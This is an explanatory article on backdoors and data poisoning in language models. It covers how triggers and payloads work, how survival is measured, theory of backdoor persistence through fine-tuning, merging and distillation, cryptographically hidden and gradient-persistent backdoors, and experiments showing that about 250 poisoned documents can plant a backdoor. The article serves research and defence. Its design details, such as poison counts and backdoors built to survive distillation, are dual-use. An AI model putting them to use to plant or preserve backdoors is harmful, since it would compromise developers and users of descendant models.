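# Survival of Backdoors and Poisoned Behaviours through Fine-Tuning, Merging and Distillation

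## Backdoors, poisoned data and how models descend from one another

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a style of writing. The payload is what the model does when the trigger appears, which ranges from printing gibberish to running a command on the user's computer. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as they want.

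Most people who work with a language model did not train it from scratch. A developer takes a published model and trains it further, blends it with others, or has a smaller model imitate it, and may then publish the result for others to build on. The chain of models and datasets behind a model is its lineage. Anything earlier in the chain is upstream of the model, and anything later is a descendant. A backdoor that survives each of these steps can spread from one compromised dataset or model to many descendants whose makers never touched the attacker's data, while one that the first step usually removes will spread little beyond its source.

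### With and without a trigger

The earliest backdoors in language models used odd words or characters as triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list long text templates, themes and language switches among later triggers, and propose treating a trigger as a conditional pattern instead of a single string. A string that never occurs in normal text will not activate the backdoor by accident, but someone has to insert it into the model's input. An everyday string, such as a common folder name, can come from the victim's own machine. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both kinds of trigger.

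Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor, because a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) planted three backdoors and, separately, a set of false or biased beliefs, such as that one product is better than its rival or that the shorter of two rivers is the longer. A model that has learned such a belief gives the slanted answer to everyone who asks, an effect the paper calls "global", so this is poisoning but not a backdoor. The two can overlap, since a single attack can install a trigger and also weaken a model's refusals in general, as Li and colleagues note.

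### Two kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker's control of training data from control of the model itself. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call the corresponding attacks data poisoning and model poisoning, and observe that researchers often use "poisoning" alone for either.

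An attacker who controls only data is limited to placing text where a developer may collect it. Zhang and colleagues assume that this attacker can supply up to 0.1% of the pretraining data, or one billion tokens in every trillion (a token is a word or a piece of one). The attacker does not know the model's architecture and cannot choose when the text appears in training or influence any later stage. The attacker does need to guess fairly well how people will use the finished model, because the trigger has to appear during that use.

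Poisoned text may also never reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify three conditions for inclusion, over which the attacker has little or no direct control. A web page must accept the text, the crawler and text extractor must keep it, and the developer's filters must let it through. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three probabilities, which they estimate at about 0.13% for comments on public web pages. Attackers could also target the fine-tuning data that developers gather from outside contractors, though Souly and colleagues caution that researchers know less about how practical that route is.

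The other kind of attacker trains or edits a model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Until then, this attacker knows everything about the model and can change the training objective, alter weights directly and test the backdoor before anyone else sees it. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this attacker with an outsider who poisons data. The outsider has to keep the poisoned share small to escape notice, so most studies use 5% or less, while a malicious builder can poison the entire training set.

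Once a model is released, its builder cannot control whether anyone downloads it, or what fine-tuning data, merging partners and student models they use. The builder may still guess these choices well. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that people tend to distil on well-known public datasets, which an attacker can anticipate.

Experiments do not always distinguish between the two attackers. According to Fendley and colleagues, many data-poisoning papers assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and so can test the poison against it in advance. A stranger who posts comments on web pages cannot do this.

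### One model's life

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and checkpoints (intermediate versions) from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence of stages.

Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict each next token in a huge body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this case. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The Olmo team then continued training in the same way on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage they call midtraining, and then on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

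Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with good answers instead of web text. It starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them, usually in much smaller steps than pretraining, until the model answers in an assistant's format.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization, a common method, measures that gain against a frozen copy of the model.

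In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

These last three stages together are called post-training. Their order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference training, and one Olmo 3 variant skipped supervised fine-tuning. Post-training also uses much less data than pretraining. Hu and colleagues' pipeline, modelled on Olmo 3, used 100 billion tokens for pretraining, followed by about 140,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks.

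Releasing a model doesn't change its weights, but it determines what outsiders can do with the model. They can perform every operation below on published weights, but if the model is available only through a company's interface, they can just imitate it and sometimes fine-tune it.

A third party can fully fine-tune a released model by continuing to train it on new data, which may change every weight. LoRA uses fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, with far fewer entries than W, so that the model computes with W + BA. Either method is called clean fine-tuning if the new data contains no poison.

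Merging combines the weights of models that share a base. Subtracting the base's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a task vector. The person merging multiplies each of several task vectors by a chosen factor and adds the results to the base. Little or no training follows, so the merged model inherits its parents' weights in diluted or combined form. Developers also merge models in-house. For example, the Olmo team ran midtraining for their larger model twice in parallel and merged the two results.

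Distillation trains a student model, which has its own weights, to imitate a teacher. A fine-tuned or merged model starts with the attacker's altered weights, but a distilled student has to learn the backdoor from the teacher's outputs. In text distillation, the student sees only text the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution at every token, which gives it far more information, including the probabilities the teacher assigned to tokens it did not write.

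### How researchers measure survival

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR after someone has modified the model, written ASR(δ(M)), where M is the poisoned model and δ is a modification such as a fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues instead call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training compared with unpoisoned models. A backdoor whose ASR drops from 90% to 6% may therefore count as persistent in one paper and as nearly gone in another.

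An attack success rate means little on its own, so researchers compare it with the false trigger rate, the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the payload. Souly and colleagues also test strings that resemble the trigger to see how precisely the model has learned it. Scores on ordinary tasks show whether the poison did general damage that might reveal the attack. A good experiment also includes an unpoisoned control model that goes through the same later training and answers the same prompts.

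Suppose a student of a backdoored teacher complies with harmful requests on 5% of triggered prompts and 4% of prompts with no trigger. The 5% rate alone does not show that the backdoor survived, even weakly, because the trigger accounts for at most the one-point gap. With 300 prompts of each kind, the counts are 15 and 12, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.7 points, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. A one-point gap would be twice its standard error only with roughly 3,400 prompts of each kind.

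The 4% may have nothing to do with the attacker. When De Muri and colleagues distilled from a clean teacher, the students complied with harmful requests about 10% of the time, and about 20% after distillation on mathematics data. A model that had not been distilled would therefore have been the wrong control.

Scoring errors can have the same effect. When another AI model judges the answers, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how judges distort comparisons. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 4% would produce the invented student's two figures, giving 4% to a model that never complies and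 about 5% to one that complies 1% of the time.

Some payloads mostly avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues used a specific command that their unpoisoned models did not produce on any prompt, so even a low success rate in that experiment is evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

A model's answers vary between attempts, so researchers have to decide how many times to run each prompt. Hu and colleagues report both Pass@1, the share of single attempts that contain the payload, and Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contains it. If each attempt independently contains the payload with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

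| Chance on one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 4% | 73% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |

The invented student's 5% becomes 81%, which looks alarming until the ordinary prompts get 32 attempts too and their 4% becomes 73%.

The formula assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce the payload, but real prompts differ. If the average rate is 5% because each prompt has a 5% chance, 81% of prompts will produce the payload at least once in 32 attempts. If it is 5% because one prompt in twenty always produces the payload and the rest never do, the figure is still 5% after 32 attempts. For Hu and colleagues' largest model, with a rare trigger, the final rates were 1.8% on one attempt and 10.5% on 32. Equal chances would have given 44% on 32 attempts, so the payload must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts. With the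 everyday trigger, the rates were 50.9% and 92.7%.

Chouldechova and colleagues, writing about jailbreaks, say that comparing a one-attempt success rate with a many-attempt rate is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Hu and colleagues defend using 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The 32-attempt rate is a fair measure of danger but a poor way to tell whether later training has weakened a strong backdoor. If the backdoor had a similar chance of working on each prompt, a fall from 50% to 20% per attempt would barely change the 32-attempt rate.

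Even if a backdoor never fires in the checkpoint being tested, it may return after further training. A backdoor that returns was only suppressed, not removed, and the only way to tell is to train the model further and test it again. The test itself can also make a backdoor look weaker than it is. Hu and colleagues saw less of their backdoor straight after pretraining than after supervised fine-tuning, which they attributed to the base model not yet knowing the chat format.

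### Ordinary backdoors and backdoors built to survive

Many of the backdoors in these experiments were designed without considering later training. Their designers wanted the payload to appear reliably and the trigger not to go off by accident. Other researchers then fine-tuned or distilled the models to see what remained, so these tests measure how well backdoors survive without being designed to.

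Other designers prepare for a particular later step, for instance by simulating the victim's fine-tuning while they plant the backdoor. Li and colleagues describe one design in which the model behaves normally at release and the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. Tests of such designs measure what a determined attacker can achieve with the knowledge the experimenters assume the attacker has.

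Ordinary backdoors and ones designed to survive can fare very differently under the same operation. De Muri and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors barely passed to student models, while one they designed around likely distillation data reached success rates of up to about 60%. The failure of an ordinary backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted publisher is safe to build on, and we can infer little about stray poison in web data from the success of a purpose-built one. An attacker who can only place text in the training data is an intermediate case. They can write the poison in a form more likely to last, as Hu and colleagues did, but can't test it on the developer's pipeline.

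## What theory predicts about survival

Theorists usually predict how fine-tuning, merging or distillation will affect a backdoor by assuming that training takes one very small step, or that behaviour changes in proportion to changes in the weights. Real training violates both assumptions to some degree.

### Fine-tuning

θ denotes all of a model's weights, and L_b denotes the backdoor loss, the average of −log(probability of the payload) over triggered prompts. On a single prompt, a loss of 0.01 means the payload has a probability of 99%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%. The gradient of a loss has one number per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.

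A clean training step with learning rate η subtracts η times the clean gradient g_c from the weights. If g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, then for a small step

L_b(θ − ηg_c) − L_b(θ) ≈ −η (g_b · g_c).

The dot product g_b · g_c multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. When it is near zero, the gradients are almost at right angles and the clean step leaves the backdoor about as strong as before. When it is positive, the clean step also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. When it is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor.

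One reason to expect values near zero is that clean data may not train the weights a backdoor relies on. If a unit inside the network outputs zero unless the trigger is present, it adds nothing to the model's answer on clean text, and it would still add nothing if its weights were slightly different. Clean data therefore gives those weights a gradient of zero, and training on it leaves them unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) credits earlier research with identifying orthogonal gradients as a key characteristic of backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that unlearning data produces gradients parallel to the backdoor's only if the backdoored classifier gives the attacker's answer on that data where a clean one would give the correct answer. Ordinary clean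 data rarely meets this condition.

In a language model, unlike in the example, the same units serve many purposes. A triggered prompt is mostly an ordinary prompt with something added, so training that makes the normal answer more likely on the ordinary version will tend to make it more likely on the triggered version too, and the payload less likely. The dot product is then negative, and clean data that resembles the triggered prompts should weaken a backdoor faster than data on an unrelated subject.

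Even when the fine-tuning and backdoor gradients are nearly at right angles, a long run can weaken the backdoor. Suppose both gradients have length 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.01. Their dot product is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.001 each step adds 0.001 to the backdoor loss. If nothing else changed, 3,000 steps would add 3 to the loss and cut the payload's probability to about a twentieth of its original value.

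Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use the same first-order expansion to identify two properties that should help a backdoor survive: its initial strength and the compatibility of its gradient with clean training. They compared versions of a model that differed in one property while the other stayed roughly fixed, and a higher level of either property was associated with a higher attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning. Strength matters partly because a poisoned model can score the payload far above the normal answer. Clean training can then close much of that gap while the payload's probability stays near 100%, so the success rate may hold steady for a long time before it drops.

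The approximation ignores curvature, meaning the way the gradients themselves change as the weights move. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which concerns models that match images with text, gives a version with the missing term:

change in L_b ≤ −η (g_b · g_c) + ½κη²‖g_c‖².

Here κ bounds how sharply the backdoor loss curves along the step, and the result holds only while the step stays in a region where that bound applies. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second. A backdoor at right angles to the clean data could therefore survive fine-tuning with small steps but be damaged by a few large ones.

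A positive dot product at one point doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will be preserved over a whole run either. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) built an attack called P-Trojan around gradient alignment. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, they report that an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% despite a cosine similarity of 0.20. However, they measured gradients at the final layer's token representations, while the formula above uses gradients over all the weights.

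Two common training choices also change the formula. Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update for each weight separately, so the relevant dot product is between g_b and the rescaled update. Many also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, even if the data gives it no gradient. Weight decay would eventually erase an unused unit, but with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, 3,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.3%.

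The argument also applies to preference training and reinforcement learning if g_c is the gradient of the developer's objective. In reinforcement learning, if no prompt contains the trigger, the model rarely produces the payload, so the scorer has few chances to penalise it.

Theory predicts that an ordinary backdoor will fade gradually during fine-tuning on clean data. The rate depends on how closely the clean data resembles the triggered prompts, the number and size of the training steps, and how firmly the model learned the payload. Theory does not predict removal, because the backdoor loss can rise a great deal while the weights that detect the trigger barely change, and later training with a positive dot product would bring the payload back.

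### Merging

With three fine-tuned models and a common base, the merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + λ₃τ₃,

where each τ is a task vector and each λ is the factor chosen by the person merging. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, treat the backdoor as a vector of its own: the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. If the first model is the backdoored one, τ₁ is a clean task vector plus this backdoor vector b, and the merged model contains λ₁b. A plain average of the three sets every λ to one third, so a third of the backdoor vector remains.

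A third of the backdoor vector is enough only if it raises the payload's score above the normal answer's. Suppose a model chooses between the payload and a normal answer, and let m be the payload's score minus the normal answer's score on a triggered prompt. The payload is more likely when m is above zero. Suppose also that m is −5 in a model with no backdoor, and that the full backdoor vector adds 12. The attacker's model then has m = 7 and produces the payload almost every time. After averaging, the backdoor adds only 4, so m is −1 and the normal answer is more likely.

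| Models combined | Share of backdoor vector left | m | Probability of payload when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 1 | 7 | 99.9% |
| Average of three, one backdoored | 1/3 | −1 | 27% |
| Average of ten, one backdoored | 1/10 | −3.8 | 2% |
| Three task vectors at λ = 0.5, one backdoored | 1/2 | 1 | 73% |
| Average of three, two with the same backdoor | 2/3 | 3 | 95% |

In this example, the backdoor must keep about 42% (5/12) of its original size for the payload to outscore the other answer. The last column shows how much the outcome depends on how the model picks its words. At m = −1, a model that always takes the higher-scoring answer would never produce the payload, but one that samples in proportion to the probabilities would still produce it about a quarter of the time.

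Pawlak and colleagues saw something like this threshold in image models. As they scaled up the backdoor vector, accuracy on clean images held steady while the attack success rate rose sharply.

The example treats m as a linear function of the weights, but real networks are not linear in them because changes in successive layers multiply. If a backdoor depends on the product of a change in one layer and a change in the next, averaging three models leaves a third of each change and only a ninth of the product. Such a backdoor would fade faster than the table suggests.

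The other models' task vectors can also raise or lower the payload's score. In the example they had no effect on m, but Pawlak and colleagues found that adding a second attack's vector could strengthen the first attack, and that clean task vectors could weaken an attack. The merging rule also matters, because some rules do not average every weight over all the models. A rule that averaged each weight only over the models that had changed it would leave a backdoor at full size in the weights that only the attacker had changed.

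A more important exception is that the formula dilutes the task vectors but includes θ_base at full strength. If the base model already reacts to some input in a way the attacker can exploit, averaging does not dilute that reaction. Pawlak and colleagues call such inputs inherent triggers and trace the threat in merging to the attacker's access to the base model's weights.

The same holds for a backdoor planted in the base model. Every model in the merge inherits it, but it does not appear in their task vectors, which contain only the changes made during fine-tuning. Merging can weaken such a backdoor only as much as the separate fine-tunes did on average.

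The linear picture therefore predicts that a backdoor in one of several merged models should weaken as that model's share of the merge falls, and may stop working quite suddenly. A backdoor in the models' common base, however, should survive almost unchanged.

### Distillation

The teacher's outputs determine what a student can learn about a backdoor. If the trigger appears in the distillation prompts, the teacher will produce the payload and the student will train on it. This amounts to ordinary poisoning, with the teacher supplying the poisoned examples. The harder case is when no prompt contains the trigger.

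On such prompts, a well-made backdoored teacher behaves almost like a clean one, though planting the backdoor may have shifted its probabilities slightly. Suppose the probability of a certain word in a certain context rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. In logit distillation, the student receives the new probability from a single example. In text distillation, it would take about 10,000 sampled continuations of that context for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

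Even with more precise numbers, a teacher's responses without the trigger do not determine its responses with the trigger. A student could therefore match the teacher perfectly on every trigger-free distillation prompt and still have no backdoor. The behaviour can transfer only if something connects the two kinds of input, as shared starting weights can.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a teacher and a student that begin with identical weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some training loss L_T. The student then takes one small enough gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Under these conditions, the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are exactly at right angles, the student's step also lowers L_T, so the student gets slightly better at whatever the teacher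 trained on, even if the inputs are unrelated to it.

The core of the proof is short, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set it out in roughly the following form. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let J be the matrix that records how each output on the imitation inputs responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its gradient step is

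s = η JᵀJΔ.

Taking the dot product with the teacher's change gives

Δ · s = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is a squared length times a positive number and so cannot be negative. Since Δ itself points down the gradient of L_T, a step with a positive component along Δ lowers L_T to first order. This is the positive case of the fine-tuning argument. Imitation plays the part of clean training, and sharing the initial weights is what fixes the sign.

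The result still holds on average when the student trains on text sampled from the teacher instead of matching the teacher's full probabilities, because the expected gradient is the same. A finite sample adds noise and filtering the text changes its distribution, so either one weakens the guarantee.

For several reasons, the theorem does not show that backdoors pass to students. One is that JΔ can be zero, meaning that the teacher's change does not affect the outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows in a more detailed derivation that transfer depends on overlap between the gradients on the imitation inputs and those on the task inputs, and stops when they are nearly orthogonal. A unit that is active only when the trigger appears has no effect on trigger-free outputs, so its weights contribute nothing to JΔ. This inactivity protects a backdoor from clean fine-tuning,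 and it should also prevent the backdoor from passing to a student trained only on trigger-free inputs.

The guarantee also covers the teacher's whole training loss, which includes normal examples as well as triggered ones, so a student can lower the total by improving on the normal examples alone. Zhang and Chen therefore define χ as the fraction of the teacher's poison-related change that someone could reconstruct from the outputs the student imitates. In small image classifiers where the poison affected one task and the student imitated another, χ was close to zero for convolutional networks and about 0.11 for a narrow, fully connected one.

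Real distillation takes many steps, and the teacher may have moved far from the shared start. The matrix J then changes as the student learns, and later steps can move the student away from the teacher's direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a digit classifier with a few hundred thousand weights. They found that the alignment stayed weakly positive on most steps, with an average cosine of under 0.01, and that removing the alignment stopped the transfer. This supports the mechanism, but only in a small network.

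The theorem fits language models less well. It assumes plain gradient descent, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits passed between language models only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. They also saw the effect with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, which agrees with the main finding of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). These results don't contradict the theorem, because the movement it guarantees in the right direction can be too small to change behaviour, but the theorem alone cannot explain when the effect appears in language models.

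If the starting weights differ, the proof fails at its first line. The gap between the student's outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from Δ alone, and the two models have different matrices J, so the expression is no longer a squared length and its sign is no longer guaranteed. In Blank and colleagues' concrete version of this for language models, different models represent the same concept along different internal directions, so traces that help one model reconstruct a trait do little to help another.

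In theory, an ordinary backdoor should rarely pass through trigger-free data to a student whose initial weights differ from the teacher's. Transfer is more plausible when the student starts from the teacher's base model, but the theorem does not guarantee it even then.

### Proofs about hidden and persistent backdoors

The arguments so far concern backdoors that arise from training. An attacker who builds the model can also design a backdoor into it, and cryptography limits what anyone else can then do about it.

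In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) build a backdoor from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. They add a signature checker to a classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker overrides the classifier and outputs whatever the attacker requested. Otherwise, the classifier works as before.

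They prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, under the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. No efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from the original. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs does not help an observer make new ones. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the checker, but still cannot efficiently find an input that triggers it.

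A stronger theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. It shows that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even given the full weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard.

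Goldwasser and colleagues address survival separately from these two theorems. They define a network as persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the network's current weights, so gradient descent never changes them. They prove that for any neural network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that is larger by at most a constant factor, gives the same output as N on every input, and is persistent for every loss.

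The proof builds N′ from three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two still form a majority. A small change to one of the voting unit's weights does not alter the result either, because the three copies always agree. The output therefore has zero derivative with respect to every weight, and by the chain rule so does any loss computed from it. If N contains a backdoor, N′ keeps it through any amount of gradient descent.

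This proves that networks with this property can be built, but not that trained language models are like them or that ordinary training would ever produce one. The vote depends on units that switch sharply between 0 and 1, while a language model outputs probabilities that shift smoothly with its weights. The protection also covers only gradient steps. Random noise added to all the weights could alter two copies at once and change the vote. N′ also resists all fine-tuning, so a developer could not use fine-tuning to teach it anything new.

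The signature construction is closer to a practical threat. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that most natural versions of it are also persistent, because without a valid signature the checker stays inactive and its weights receive no gradient, while the rest of the network can keep learning. The gradient that was near zero in the fine-tuning argument is exactly zero here, because cryptography ensures that the developer's data never contains the trigger by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far backdoors that withstand full inspection of the weights can also be made to withstand gradient descent.

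The results give little help to an attacker who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning which inputs are paired with the attacker's response. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it too by repeating the training run, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

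The defender in this proof needs inputs already labelled as triggered or not, which may be hard to get before an attack is discovered. Kaneko's result is also about working out the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor or training it away. It does not apply to a publisher who writes a secret directly into the weights, as in the signature construction.

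## Pretraining experiments: how much poisoned data plants a backdoor

Researchers used to describe the poison in pretraining data as a percentage. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, let their attacker poison 0.1% of the training data. By this measure, large models look safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more poison to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of poison an attacker needs actually grows with the amount of training data.

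### 250 documents

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds.

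The payload was gibberish. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 ordinary prompts and compared the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, since the text was visibly incoherent at that point. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not work.

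The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is a very small part of any of these training sets.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. An attacker who had to supply 0.1% of the largest training set would need 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many as this attack used. Models of different sizes also picked up the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

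Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues ran more detailed tests by resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Starting from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, or almost at the end made little difference. When poison filled a large part of each batch, the model needed somewhat more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate weight updates.

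The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was trained to comply with harmful requests in the presence of a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. For a language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. The learning rate had a much larger effect, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

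For the Llama runs, they fitted the formula

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−k), with k = 0.86^β,

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only three or four. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same data about as well, so it is a description of these runs and probably not a law.

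### Why the count matters more than the percentage

The gradient argument about fine-tuning suggests an explanation. If training on clean text barely changes a backdoor, the clean batches between two poisoned documents undo little of the first document's effect, so the effects of the poisoned documents add up. Whether the backdoor forms then depends on how many times training pushes the weights towards the payload.

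Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage to models rather than backdoors. They corrupted a fraction of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the poison rate. This fits the same explanation, because without a trigger, the corrupted and clean text train the model towards different predictions on the same kinds of input, and the result depends on their proportions.

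In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solve a toy model of a classifier under attack. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and changes the labels of those examples. If the classifier can use only fixed features, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and the strength needed scales only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong when the classifier can learn a feature, compared with ten times when it cannot.

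They describe this as consistent with a near-constant count, but it is only partly consistent. In their model, a smaller poisoned fraction always requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger as the fraction fell 22-fold. Under the better of the two formulas, the trigger would have had to be about 2.2 times as strong, unless the original was stronger than necessary.

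Graf and colleagues provide a rough check from pretraining, although they fixed the percentage of poison rather than the count. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing a small amount of text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the attacker's choice. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which allows comparisons between models given similar amounts of poison at very different percentages.

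| Approximate poison tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Shift | Larger model, a tenth of the share | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 65M at 0.01% | +9.5 points | 709M at 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150M at 0.01% | +16.0 points | 1.3B at 0.001% | +11.2 points |
| 3 million | 65M at 0.1% | +18.6 points | 709M at 0.01% | +17.6 points |
| 5–6 million | 150M at 0.1% | +20.1 points | 1.3B at 0.01% | +18.7 points |

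The shift is the difference from a clean model of the same size. In three of the four rows, a tenfold difference in the share of poison barely changed the result, though the second row fits this pattern less well. Each figure comes from 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so gaps of a few points mean little. Model size also varies within each row, and larger models learn faster, which could hide some of the effect of dilution.

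Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Every request came from a user with the same first name, which was the trigger, and every answer was a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. After training on this data alone, the models answered unrelated questions from that user like a nineteenth-century writer at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other. The rate stayed low for users with other names.

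They explain this by saying that the original 600 examples are ambiguous. The first name and the question about birds always occur together, so the examples don't show that the old-fashioned style depends on the name. The clean examples supply that contrast. A minimum amount of poison is still necessary. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of training, the rate was only 7.7%. Clean data on unrelated tasks did not produce the effect by itself, so the effect may be weaker in pretraining, where most text looks nothing like the poison.

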